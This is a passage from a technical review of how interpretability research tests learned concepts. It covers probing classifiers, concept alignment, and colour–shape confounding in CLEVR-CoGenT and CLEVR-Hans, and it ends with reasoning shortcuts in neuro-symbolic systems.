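Two random picks of three neighbours from the other 111 concepts would overlap by 3/111, or about 0.03, on average. Training a concept embedding model twice therefore gave neighbourhoods that were no more alike than random ones. This is the most convincing result in the study because it doesn't depend on a judgement about which concepts should be close. It also makes two of the other columns less informative, because vectors whose neighbours change with every training run will look fragile under any disturbance and will score about 0.97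 for responsiveness even if they don't respond to anything.

Raman and colleagues' simplest test does depend on such a view. It uses pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit always has its own colour; every 2, for example, is green. A set of vectors passes the test for a concept if the digit's nearest neighbour is its colour, and vice versa. TCAV, Concept2Vec and the label basis passed for 100% of the concepts, and concept embedding models for 87%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Two perfect runs and one at 60% would give these figures. Raman and colleagues conclude that concept embedding models fail to capture even straightforward relationships.

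The relationship being tested is that "2" and "green" occur together. If a model looked only at colour and had learned the same thing under both names, its vectors for "2" and "green" would be almost identical, and it would pass the test perfectly. A model that recognises the 2 by its shape and green by its hue would be less likely to place the two vectors close together, and might fail. The test therefore can't show whether the score of 87% reflects a missed relationship or a correctly drawn distinction.

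By the same standard, "red" and "green" in CLEVR would be unrelated, because no object has both colours, yet Han and colleagues treat them as a prime example of related concepts. These are two different definitions of "related", and a single distance between vectors can't satisfy both. VCML partly avoids this problem because it has a separate network for each relation and doesn't require all related concepts to be close.

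Raman and colleagues defend their standard partly on the grounds that it is useful. When an expert corrects some of a model's concepts, the label basis can help fill in the rest. For example, if the expert confirms that a bird has gray wings, it probably has a gray tail too. Filling in concepts this way improved accuracy on birds, whereas using the vectors from TCAV or concept embedding models lowered it by up to ten points. This is a good reason to record which concepts occur together, but it isn't evidence about whether a model's "gray tail" refers to tails, since a model that always predicted tail color from the wings would often be right too.

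They also compared their measures with an existing measure of impurity, based on how well one concept's vector predicts another concept. On most datasets, more robust vectors had lower impurity. But the impurity measure doesn't penalise a vector for predicting another concept as well as the true labels do. With the coloured digits, the label "green" predicts "2" perfectly, so a model that had confused the two would presumably not be penalised.

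In a further experiment, Raman and colleagues varied how often digit and colour matched, from 0% to 100%, and found that concept embedding models became more accurate as matches became more frequent. They see this as a benefit because the model has two sources of information about the digit. But the model could equally have begun to infer the digit from the colour. Distinguishing these explanations would require training the model on digits with matching colours and then showing it a 2 in the colour of a 7.

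## What does a successful probe show?

The coloured digits show how a concept could pass a test for the wrong reason. How much we can conclude from a pass depends on which part of the system we test and which objects we include.

### Built-in and added classifiers

When Mao and colleagues compared NS-CL's classifications with CLEVR's labels, they examined a classifier that is built into the system and used by its executor. `Filter(cube)` gets its numbers from the formula for "cube", so the answer depends on them. In the earlier worked example, the system gave "brown" a probability of 0.885 as the colour of the cube behind the cylinder. If someone changes the large cube's probability of being a cube from 0.88 to 0, and nothing else, the same calculation makes "gray" the most probable answer, at 0.56. (The finished system's checks would stop the run instead.)

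Many other tests train a new classifier on a model's internal vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of such tests on language models, describes the usual set-up. The original model f turns an input x into an internal representation f_l(x), and researchers train a separate classifier g to predict some property z from that representation. The model doesn't use g to produce its own answers. The networks that Han and colleagues attached to NS-CL to recognise synonyms also count as added when the questions are about images, because the executor doesn't need them to answer those questions.

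A toy version of NS-CL with two shapes and two colours shows the difference. Suppose the embedding of "cube" is (1, 0), the constants are the same as before, and the shape operator produces these vectors:

| Object | Shape vector | Probability of "cube" |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.95 |
| Green cube | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.95 |
| Red sphere | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.00 |
| Green sphere | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 |

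An added classifier can read colour from the shape vectors perfectly, because the second number is positive for red objects and negative for green ones. But the system's concept of "cube" doesn't depend on colour, so it treats red and green cubes exactly alike. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says such information may be "leftover" from earlier processing.

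### When the classifier learns the task by itself

An added classifier can also succeed by memorising its training labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, choosing from 45 tags. Then they set a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred. Since the tags follow no rule, a classifier can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Their results, in per cent and percentage points, included:

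| Added classifier | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task. But the network with 1,000 units also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can even reverse a ranking. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the classifier memorise the word's random tag.

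For CLEVR, one could label each of the 96 kinds of object "A" or "B" at random and train a classifier on the object vectors. A flexible classifier would probably do well, because there are only 96 labels to memorise and every kind occurs in training. If the same type of classifier learned to recognise cubes, that would be little evidence of how the vectors represent shape. One could learn more by leaving some kinds of cube and sphere out of the classifier's training and testing it on those, because memorised labels would not help there.

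Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. According to Belinkov, they also recommend the most complex classifier available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. That makes sense if the total amount matters. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that a representation can't contain more information about a property than its input does. The pixels of a CLEVR image already determine every object's colour and shape, so a powerful enough classifier could find cubes from the pixels alone, without NS-CL. To judge what a system has learned, it is more useful to know how easily a classifier can extract the property.

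Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluate a probe by how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. The message is short when a simple rule connects the vectors to the labels, because the labels then don't have to be spelled out individually. On one layer, a classifier scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but the message was 85 kilobits long for the real task and 470 for the control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites these figures in comparing the methods.

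### Removing the information

None of these measures shows whether the model uses the information the classifier detected. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property never varied, so information about it could not help with the task. Classifiers trained on the models' representations could still predict the property.

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the toy example, this means setting the second number in each shape vector to zero. The probability of "cube" would rise from 0.95 to 0.99 for both cubes, because their vectors would point in exactly the same direction as the embedding. No object would change its classification, so the system wasn't using colour to recognise cubes. The small rise also shows that removing irrelevant information from a vector can still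 change the output.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's vectors, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier could do hardly better than always guessing the commonest value. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All the accuracies below are in per cent:

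| Property | Added classifier | Commonest value | Words, before | Words, property removed | Words, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
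| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's word prediction far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The starts and ends of phrases were easy to extract, but BERT predicted words slightly better without them. Elazar and colleagues conclude that an added classifier's accuracy doesn't indicate how important a property is. The table supports this, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between the two.

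Two of the results need qualifying. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations as important, but removing them took out 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage. The table also describes a setting in which BERT can see the word it has to predict. When the word was hidden, as it mostly is in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions. So BERT may make some use of that information after all.

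*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that the 2020 removal procedure also takes out information other than the target. It recommends two more precise methods, one of which uses the average vector of each class to find the directions to remove. But *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that, with all the leading methods it tested, changing the target property more thoroughly disturbed other properties more. It also found that changing a property to a different value worked more reliably than erasing it.

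Newer models have similar gaps. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, which both process images and text. In both models, probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. Changing the vectors along a single direction had the intended effect in Chameleon. In BAGEL's image-understanding path, neither this nor removing several directions at once had a spatially selective effect, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

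*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that an added classifier relied on with those that the model's output was sensitive to. Disabling features in both sets changed the model's output much more often than disabling the same number of features that only the classifier used. Added classifiers therefore do find some of what a model uses. Belinkov's review also describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used an added classifier to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. High accuracy is a good reason to try an intervention, but the intervention is still needed to show that the model uses what the classifier found.

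### When two properties always go together

NS-CL's built-in classifiers avoid most of these problems, since nobody trains anything new and the executor is known to use their output. A test of them can still fail to show what a concept tracks. Suppose the test scenes contain 1,000 objects:

| | Cube | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| **Brown** | 500 | 0 |
| **Gray** | 0 | 500 |

If a test set has 500 brown cubes and 500 objects that are neither brown nor cubes, a "cube" concept that detects shape and one that detects brown will accept and reject the same objects. Both will score 100%, and any other score computed from their outputs on this data will also be the same for both. Testing a million objects instead of 1,000 would make no difference if the larger set still had no cubes of other colors and no brown objects of other shapes.

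Now suppose there are 250 objects in each cell:

| What "cube" detects | Accuracy on the first set | Accuracy on the balanced set | Gray cubes accepted | Brown cylinders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube-shaped | 100% | 100% | 250 | 0 |
| Brown | 100% | 50% | 0 | 250 |
| Brown and cube-shaped | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Brown or cube-shaped | 100% | 75% | 250 | 250 |

The last two concepts have the same accuracy even on the balanced set, and only the separate counts distinguish them. Separate counts matter even more when exceptions are rare. If 980 objects follow the old pattern and the other 20 are gray cubes and brown cylinders, the brown-detector scores 98% but is wrong about all 20 exceptions. A shape detector that makes random errors 2% of the time would have about the same accuracy, but it would probably get all or nearly all of the exceptions right.

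Standard CLEVR scenes are balanced across colour and shape, so testing NS-CL on them would have exposed any confusion between the two. It would not have exposed reliance on a feature that always accompanies a shape, such as a particular kind of shadow.

Added classifiers have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network can reach high accuracy by relying on something that only correlates with it. Removing a concept doesn't help either if the data has two empty cells, because the labels for "cube" and "brown" are then identical, and a procedure that removes whatever predicts one also removes whatever predicts the other. Elazar and colleagues also check whether performance recovers when they give the model the correct value of the removed property. Here, performance would recover regardless of which property the model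 had been using.

### What alignment requires

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define what it means for a learned variable to match a human concept. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each property of the scene, such as colour or shape. The person turns a knob and watches which of the system's variables change. If only one variable changes, and it changes predictably, the person can name it after the knob.

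In the definition, G₁, G₂ and so on are the properties, and M_j is a variable in the system, such as the probability of "cube". The function π assigns one property to each variable. The variables are aligned with the properties if each can be written as

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

where N_j is independent noise, and if two conditions hold:

- As long as the assigned property stays fixed, M_j doesn't change, even if someone forcibly changes the other properties. Every property that a person should be able to recognise also needs at least one variable.
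- As the assigned property increases, the average value of M_j always rises or always falls.

The word "forcibly" distinguishes this from an ordinary accuracy test. In the first set of 1,000 objects, every cube is brown, so the brown-detector's average output for cubes is 1. If someone turned all the objects into cubes without changing their colours, half would still be gray and the average would be 0.5. If they also painted everything gray, the average would be 0. Marconato and colleagues use a measure whose original form compares the last two averages. It gives 0.5 for the brown-detector and would give 0 for a true shape detector.

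The brown-detector satisfies both conditions if π assigns it to colour. It follows colour consistently, but it is named "cube". A test of "cube" therefore has to check that the variable follows shape, not just that it follows a single property. The "brown or cube-shaped" concept can't be aligned with either property, because changing either one can change its output while the other stays fixed.

The second condition excludes variables that depend on only one property but in a scrambled way. A "size" variable that gave 0.9 for small objects, 0.1 for medium ones and 0.6 for large ones would meet the first condition but be hard to interpret. The condition allows either direction, so a variable that is high for spheres and low for cubes can still be aligned with shape. Someone who names variables after adjusting them would notice the direction. NS-CL's concepts are named before training, so their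 values also have to run in the direction the names imply.

Alignment is stricter than accuracy even when the test data is balanced. If "cube" has a probability of 0.97 for brown cubes and 0.93 for gray ones, every cube is classified as a cube and accuracy is perfect. But the probability still depends on colour, which violates the first condition. This is concept leakage, and Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables don't have it. They add that slight misalignment rarely matters, since people understand each other without using words in exactly the same way.

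Marconato and colleagues distinguish alignment from faithfulness. They also think a system should be aligned with the concepts of the particular person using it, because people have different concepts.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a broader definition. A function is interpretable to a person if translating its inputs into the person's terms and reasoning from there always gives the same result as running the function and translating its output. They stress that checking this on a sample doesn't guarantee it for new inputs. A full check of images with just 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels would need a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. (They write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is actually far larger, but nobody could fill in the table anyway.)

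Barbiero and colleagues' solution is to check the function on a small number of concepts instead of pixels. For NS-CL, this mainly helps with the executor, which was already easy to check. They call a translation between two words sound if both words apply to the same objects. In the first set of 1,000 objects, "cube-shaped" and "brown" are both sound translations of the system's "cube".

CLEVR's rendering software comes close to giving separate control over each property, because it can redraw a scene with only one object's colour changed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also recommends this kind of data for probes, such as a picture in which a dog has been changed to a cat. The table below compares four ways of testing a "cube" concept.

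| Test | What passing supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on familiar data:** compare the concept with the labels on scenes like those in training | The concept picks out the right objects in such scenes | Whether it tracks shape or something that always accompanies shape there |
| **Accuracy with correlations broken:** include gray cubes and brown cylinders, and count each group separately | The concept doesn't rely on colour in place of shape | Whether it relies on a property that still accompanies shape, perhaps one that nobody labelled |
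| **Intervention on the concept:** change its value inside the system and run the program again | The answer depends on this value | Whether the value means "cube"; a brown-detector would also pass |
| **Editing irrelevant parts of the image:** repaint the object or change the background, but keep its shape | The concept ignores what the edit changed, at least in these images | Whether it responds to shape at all, since a concept that accepts every object would also pass |

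## Can a concept carry the right name and track the wrong property?

CLEVR's designers published a ready-made test with gray cubes and brown cylinders. CLEVR-CoGenT consists of CLEVR scenes in two splits, which pair colours and shapes in opposite ways:

| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinders | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow |
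| Spheres | any colour | any colour |

A system trains on split A (70,000 images and 700,000 questions), then answers questions about new scenes from both splits. If its concept "cube" tracks the cube shape, it should do equally well on both.

### How colour can stand in for shape

All the labels in split A are correct, but they fit more than one way of recognising a cube. This rule, for example, never makes a mistake there:

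```
if the object is a ball                  → sphere
else if gray, blue, brown or yellow      → cube
else                                     → cylinder
```

A network that follows the rule still has to learn what spheres look like, because they come in every colour, but it never has to use shape to tell a cube from a cylinder. It can't do the reverse and use shape in place of colour, because knowing that an object is a cube only narrows its colour down to four.

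A network that recognises shape gets the same perfect score on split A as one that uses colour, so training will probably produce whichever method is easier to learn. Colour is visible in almost any patch of an object, while telling a cube from a cylinder requires looking at edges and outlines.

On split B, the rule swaps the two names. Suppose a scene contains two red cubes, a gray cylinder and a blue sphere:

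| Question | Correct answer | Answer with the colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| How many cubes are there? | 2 | 1 |
| What shape is the gray object? | cylinder | cube |
| Are the two red objects the same shape? | yes | yes |
| Is there a cylinder? | yes | yes |
| What color is the sphere? | blue | blue |

The red objects still match because both now have the same wrong name, and the answer about the cylinder is right only by luck. Accuracy on split B can therefore stay well above zero even if the system misnames every cube and cylinder.

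### What happened to Neural-Symbolic VQA

In 2018 Yi and colleagues trained their scene parser on 4,000 labelled images that followed split A's restrictions, and their question parser on split A's questions. They compared the system with four others, then trained all five further on examples from split B. Accuracy is in per cent:

| System | A | B | A, after more training on B | B, after more training on B |
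|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with spatial attention | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| IEP | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 96.9 |
| TbD | 98.8 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Neural-Symbolic VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 98.9 |

Neural-Symbolic VQA was the most accurate system on split A and the least accurate on split B. Its accuracy fell by 36 points, while the other systems, including the two end-to-end networks (FiLM and the one with spatial attention), lost between 12 and 23. Yi and colleagues traced the drop to the scene parser, which had learned to classify shape by colour.

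The detector's classes may have made this worse. It uses 48 classes for standard CLEVR, and 16 of them, such as "red rubber cube", have no examples in split A. If it used the same classes for CoGenT, which the paper doesn't specify, it had no training examples of the right class for a red cube and would have had to get either the colour or the shape wrong.

After the scene parser trained only on 1,000 labelled images from split B, its accuracy rose to 98.9% on B but fell to 64.9% on A (last two columns of the table). The parser had apparently replaced its colour rule with the opposite one. TbD kept 96.9% on split A after its own further training, so such a drop isn't inevitable.

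Three other changes did work on both splits:

| Change to the scene parser | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 4,000 images from A and 1,000 from B | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| A separate shape network that receives only gray-scale images | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| A scene parser trained on standard CLEVR images | 99.8 | 99.7 |

The mixed images work because neither colour rule fits them. The gray-scale network used no data from split B and scored slightly lower on it than on split A, perhaps because a gray-scale picture preserves some information about colour (yellow objects look lighter than brown ones, for example).

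The last row is the best evidence for the diagnosis. The question parser in this version had trained only on split A, yet the system scored 99.7% on split B once it had a reliable scene parser. The question parser and the executor therefore can't have caused the original failure.

This episode is evidence both for and against the claim of transparency. On split A, the object table was correct and the traces were easy to follow, but a person reading them would have formed a false belief about how the system recognised cubes.

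However, the separate parts made the fault easy to locate and fix. Yi and colleagues could replace the scene parser without changing anything else or adding new questions or programs. The gray-scale repair would be hard to copy in an end-to-end network like FiLM, because a network given only gray-scale images couldn't answer questions about colour.

The separation therefore helped with repair, but it did not reveal that repair was needed while the test scenes resembled the training scenes. Every successful repair also used information from outside split A, either labelled images with other combinations or a person's knowledge that colour has nothing to do with shape. Removing colour from a picture is also unusually easy, and no similar filter would remove an object's material and leave its shape intact.

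### The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner on the same test

Mao and colleagues report that when they trained NS-CL's visual concepts directly on split A, the model also learned to classify shape by colour, even though it has a separate vector space for each attribute. They say it did poorly on split B but give no figure.

The fault can arise because nothing forces the shape operator to respond to shape. Suppose that after training on split A it responds only to colour, mapping gray cubes to one direction and red cylinders to a perpendicular one. A red cube then gets the same shape vector as a red cylinder. If the two concept embeddings point in these two directions, the constants from the earlier examples give the red cube a probability of 0.99 for "cylinder" and 0.01 for "cube". The error is in the operator, so moving the embeddings named "cube" and "cylinder" can't fix it, because no embedding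 can be close to the red cubes and far from the red cylinders.

Mao and colleagues therefore froze pretrained attribute operators while training the concept embeddings and the question parser on split A. Accuracy was 98.8% on split A and 98.9% on split B. If a frozen operator already maps cubes of all colours to the same region, a "cube" embedding trained on gray cubes will also fit red ones.

How impressive this is depends on the operators' pretraining data, which neither the main text nor the appendices specify. They probably weren't pretrained on split A alone, since training on it produced the fault. If they were pretrained on standard CLEVR scenes, the shape operator had already been trained on red cubes and gray cylinders, and the experiment resembles the one in which Yi's group used a scene parser trained on standard CLEVR.

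The result shows that a good shape space makes "cube" easy to learn from a biased sample. Mao and colleagues present it as evidence that NS-CL generalises to new combinations of attributes, but it doesn't show that NS-CL can learn the space itself from such a sample.

A later experiment comes closer to showing that. Han and colleagues made similar splits and trained on images from A plus either 200 or 20 from B. They also included metaconcept questions, which indicated that "cube" describes shape and not colour. These are the accuracies on new images from B, in per cent:

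| System | With 200 images from B | With 20 images from B |
|---|---|---|
| GRU-CNN | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MAC | 94.2 | 79.7 |
| NS-CL with added networks | 98.5 | 95.7 |
| VCML | 98.9 | 95.1 |

Guessing would give 50% here, so the numbers aren't comparable with those on CoGenT's own questions. Still, 20 counterexamples and some facts about words were enough for NS-CL to avoid most of the confusion. On scenes like those in training, MAC scored 99.1% and both NS-CL and VCML scored 99.7%, so ordinary validation would have shown little of the 16-point gap between MAC and NS-CL.

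Han and colleagues credit the way their system and the extended NS-CL integrate concepts with metaconcepts. They may be right, but unlike MAC, both systems also work on separate objects and have a fixed executor. The main text gives no results for the 20 images alone, without the metaconcept questions, so it is unclear how much the questions contributed.

### When the concepts are right and the rule is wrong

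A system can also recognise every cube correctly and then use its colour when it should use its shape. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, created a dataset called CLEVR-Hans, after the horse, to study confounders of this kind. The task is image classification, with no questions. A system sees a CLEVR-style scene and has to assign it to a class. The smaller version of the dataset has three:

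| Class | What defines it | Confounder in training and validation | In the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always gray | The cube has a random colour |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None | No change |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. The larger version has seven classes, four of them confounded, and includes rules about position. In one class, a small cyan object stands in front of two red ones, and in training the cyan object is always a cube.

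The validation images contain the same confounders as the training images, so the common practice of selecting the model with the best validation score does not protect against them.

Stammer and colleagues built a neuro-symbolic model with two parts. The first, Slot Attention, is a network that divides an image's features among up to ten slots and describes each object by its shape, size, colour, material and position. They pretrained it on standard CLEVR scenes with labelled objects. The second, a Set Transformer, is a network for unordered inputs that predicts the image's class from these descriptions.

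The paper calls this a neuro-symbolic concept learner, but the model learns almost the reverse of what NS-CL learns. It had already learned its concepts from labels, and had to learn from the classification training how to reason with them.

Stammer and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary image network, or CNN, and tried to correct both by giving feedback on their explanations. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

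| Model | 3 classes, confounded | 3 classes, clean | 7 classes, confounded | 7 classes, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| CNN with feedback | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Neuro-symbolic | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Neuro-symbolic with feedback | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

Without feedback, the neuro-symbolic model lost 17 points of accuracy on the clean images of the three-class version. On class 1, where the cube was no longer gray, its accuracy was only 53.0%. Perception errors can't explain most of the loss, because Slot Attention was trained on scenes with large cubes in all eight colours. The model would normally have described a large red cube correctly, but its classifier had learned to rely on the cube being gray.

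### Correcting the rule through its explanations

To find out which entries the classifier relied on, Stammer and colleagues used Integrated Gradients. This method starts with a list of zeros, moves gradually towards the actual object descriptions, and records how strongly the output responds to each entry on the way:

IG_j = z_j × (average of ∂g/∂z_j along the path from 0 to z)

Here z_j is one entry, such as "gray", and g is the score for a class. In a toy classifier with the score 0.2 × large + 0.2 × cube + 0.6 × gray, a large gray cube scores 1.0 and a large red cube scores 0.4. For the gray cube, the method assigns 0.2 to "large", 0.2 to "cube" and 0.6 to "gray". Someone who knows that gray shouldn't matter can identify the confounder from this explanation.

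For the main experiment, the researchers simulated a user who supplied the true class rule for every training image. They then penalized the squared difference between the model's explanation and this rule. On the three-class version, accuracy on clean images rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. When they replaced the output of Slot Attention with the true object descriptions, the corrected classifier was almost perfect, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from perception.

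This is a favourable setting for correction, since the user already knew the rule the model was supposed to discover. The explanations' error relative to the true rules also fell by 73%, but this is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the penalty trained the model to reduce that error.

The CNN's only explanations were heat maps, and the simulated user marked which objects in the picture were relevant. This feedback raised its accuracy by less than half a point with three classes, but by almost five points with seven. A heat map can direct the network to the large cube, but it can't separate the cube's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Stammer and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured digits, on which a simple CNN scored 100% in training and 23% in the test. It misclassified a 0 as a 9 because of its colour, even though the heat map correctly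 highlighted the 0.

A user may not know the whole rule or want to state it. In another experiment, the only feedback was "never gray", applied to all images and classes. The more sensitive the class predictions were to small changes in an object's "gray" entry, the larger the penalty. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%.

Overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which the paper describes as a minor advantage. But class 1 improved by 30 points, and the three classes have equally many test images, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen, from 96.1% before the feedback to 83.1% after it. The "never gray" feedback therefore moved errors between classes more than it removed them. Results also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points for overall accuracy.

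The classifier could also partly get around such a rule. Each object has exactly one of eight colours, so an object that is not red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan or yellow must be gray. A classifier that counts each of those seven colours as evidence against class 1 still scores gray cubes higher for that class without using the "gray" entry. The rule "never use colour" would prevent this, but it would make class 3 impossible to recognise, because blue and yellow are part of its definition.

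### A confounded concept and a confounded rule

Both kinds of fault can make a system mishandle a large red cube, but they respond differently to the same tests:

| | Confounded concept (CoGenT) | Confounded rule (CLEVR-Hans) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the large red cube | "large, red, cylinder" | "large, red, cube" |
| What goes wrong | `filter_shape[cube]` leaves the object out | The classifier doesn't accept it as the cube of class 1 |
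| Comparing descriptions with labels, on scenes with free colours | Reveals the fault | Finds nothing wrong |
| Changing "red" to "gray" in the description and running the reasoning again | Changes nothing | Can change the class, which reveals the fault |
| Part to repair | The scene parser | The classifier |

In the systems of 2018 and 2019, programmers wrote the executor, so training could introduce a confounded rule only in the translation from question to program. CLEVR-Hans shows what can happen when training also determines the rule. Stammer and colleagues cite NS-CL when they conclude that neuro-symbolic concept learners can behave like Clever Hans, but CLEVR-Hans is not evidence that NS-CL's own concepts are confounded.

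### Does a concept depend on the right part of the image?

The confounders so far were properties of the object itself, but a "cube" concept could also react to the background or to a neighbouring object. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that choose a label from their predicted concepts alone. Like the object table of the 2018 system, these concepts are supposed to explain everything the model does after predicting them.

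Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as a smallest set of input features, such as pixels, from which one can fully determine whether the concept applies. For "red fruit", this might be the pixels of the fruit without the bowl or the table. A model respects locality if nothing outside the region affects its prediction. They measure this in three ways:

- *Locality leakage* keeps the local region fixed and searches for the change elsewhere that alters the prediction most. The altered image may look like nothing in the real world.
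- *Locality intervention* looks for another image in the dataset with the same true value for the concept but the most different prediction.
- *Locality masking* covers parts of the image with a constant value. Covering the concept's own region should change the prediction, while covering the region of an unrelated concept should not.

In symbols, the leakage for concept j in image x is

max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, over all x′ that agree with x inside the local region

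where g_j is the predicted probability. To take an invented case of masking, suppose a model gives a cube a probability of 0.95 for "cube". If this falls to 0.05 when someone covers the cube, the model is using the right region. If it also falls to 0.60 when someone covers a sphere at the other end of the scene, then the prediction depends partly on the sphere.

Raman and colleagues found that many concept-based models used in practice fail to respect locality, and they attribute this to concept predictors that can't always tell distinct concepts apart. Failures also occurred in datasets without a shortcut to exploit, so removing correlations from the training data, which worked for CoGenT, may not be enough to make a concept depend on the right part of the image.

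The three measures test slightly different things. Leakage and masking could reveal that a "red fruit" concept responds to the bowl, but not that it responds to round fruit, a mistake the paper uses as an example, because roundness and redness belong to the same region. A scene parser that recognises cubes by their colour would also pass both tests.

Locality intervention could detect a "cube" concept that tracks color, since a gray cube and a red cube share the true value "cube" but would get very different predictions. It would need images from both of CoGenT's splits, because split A has no red cubes. Despite its name, the measure compares whole images and doesn't require the local regions to match, so a high value can also come from a cube that is small or partly hidden. Because it takes the largest difference, a single badly misclassified image is enough to produce a high value.

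Masking parts of the image would be an informative test for NS-CL, because its object features also draw on the whole image. Covering a distant sphere shouldn't affect whether the model classifies an object as red, but "large" and "left of" depend on a region that extends well beyond the object's outline. Testers have to decide how far that region extends before they can count a change as a fault.

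## Why can training on answers leave the meaning of concepts open?

In CoGenT's split A, "cube" could track colour because colour and shape were correlated. Training on answers can produce the wrong concepts even without such a correlation. Suppose a driving system has to stop the car if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its networks label every pedestrian "red light" and every red light "pedestrian", the rule still gives the right decision in every possible scene. More images wouldn't help, because no decision depends on which of the two is present.

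Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* to introduce reasoning shortcuts. A model uses a reasoning shortcut when it assigns unintended meanings to concepts but still gives correct answers in training. Marconato and others began to develop the theory of these shortcuts in 2023. In the example, the car's explanation, "stop, because there is a red light", would be false even though the decision is right. The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. An ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency would drive on with pedestrians in front of it.

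### Counting the possible meanings

Let g stand for the true concepts in a scene and β for the fixed rule that turns concepts into an answer. In VQA, β is the program for a question, run by the executor. A map α gives, for each g, the concepts that the system predicts. The correct map leaves everything as it is, so α(g) = g. Any other map is a shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training

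To count the shortcuts, one goes through all the maps that the networks could learn, keeps those that satisfy this condition, and subtracts one for the correct map:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α Π_g 1[β(α(g)) = β(g)] − 1

The expression 1[...] is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula multiplies these values over all the g in training, so a single wrong answer eliminates a map.

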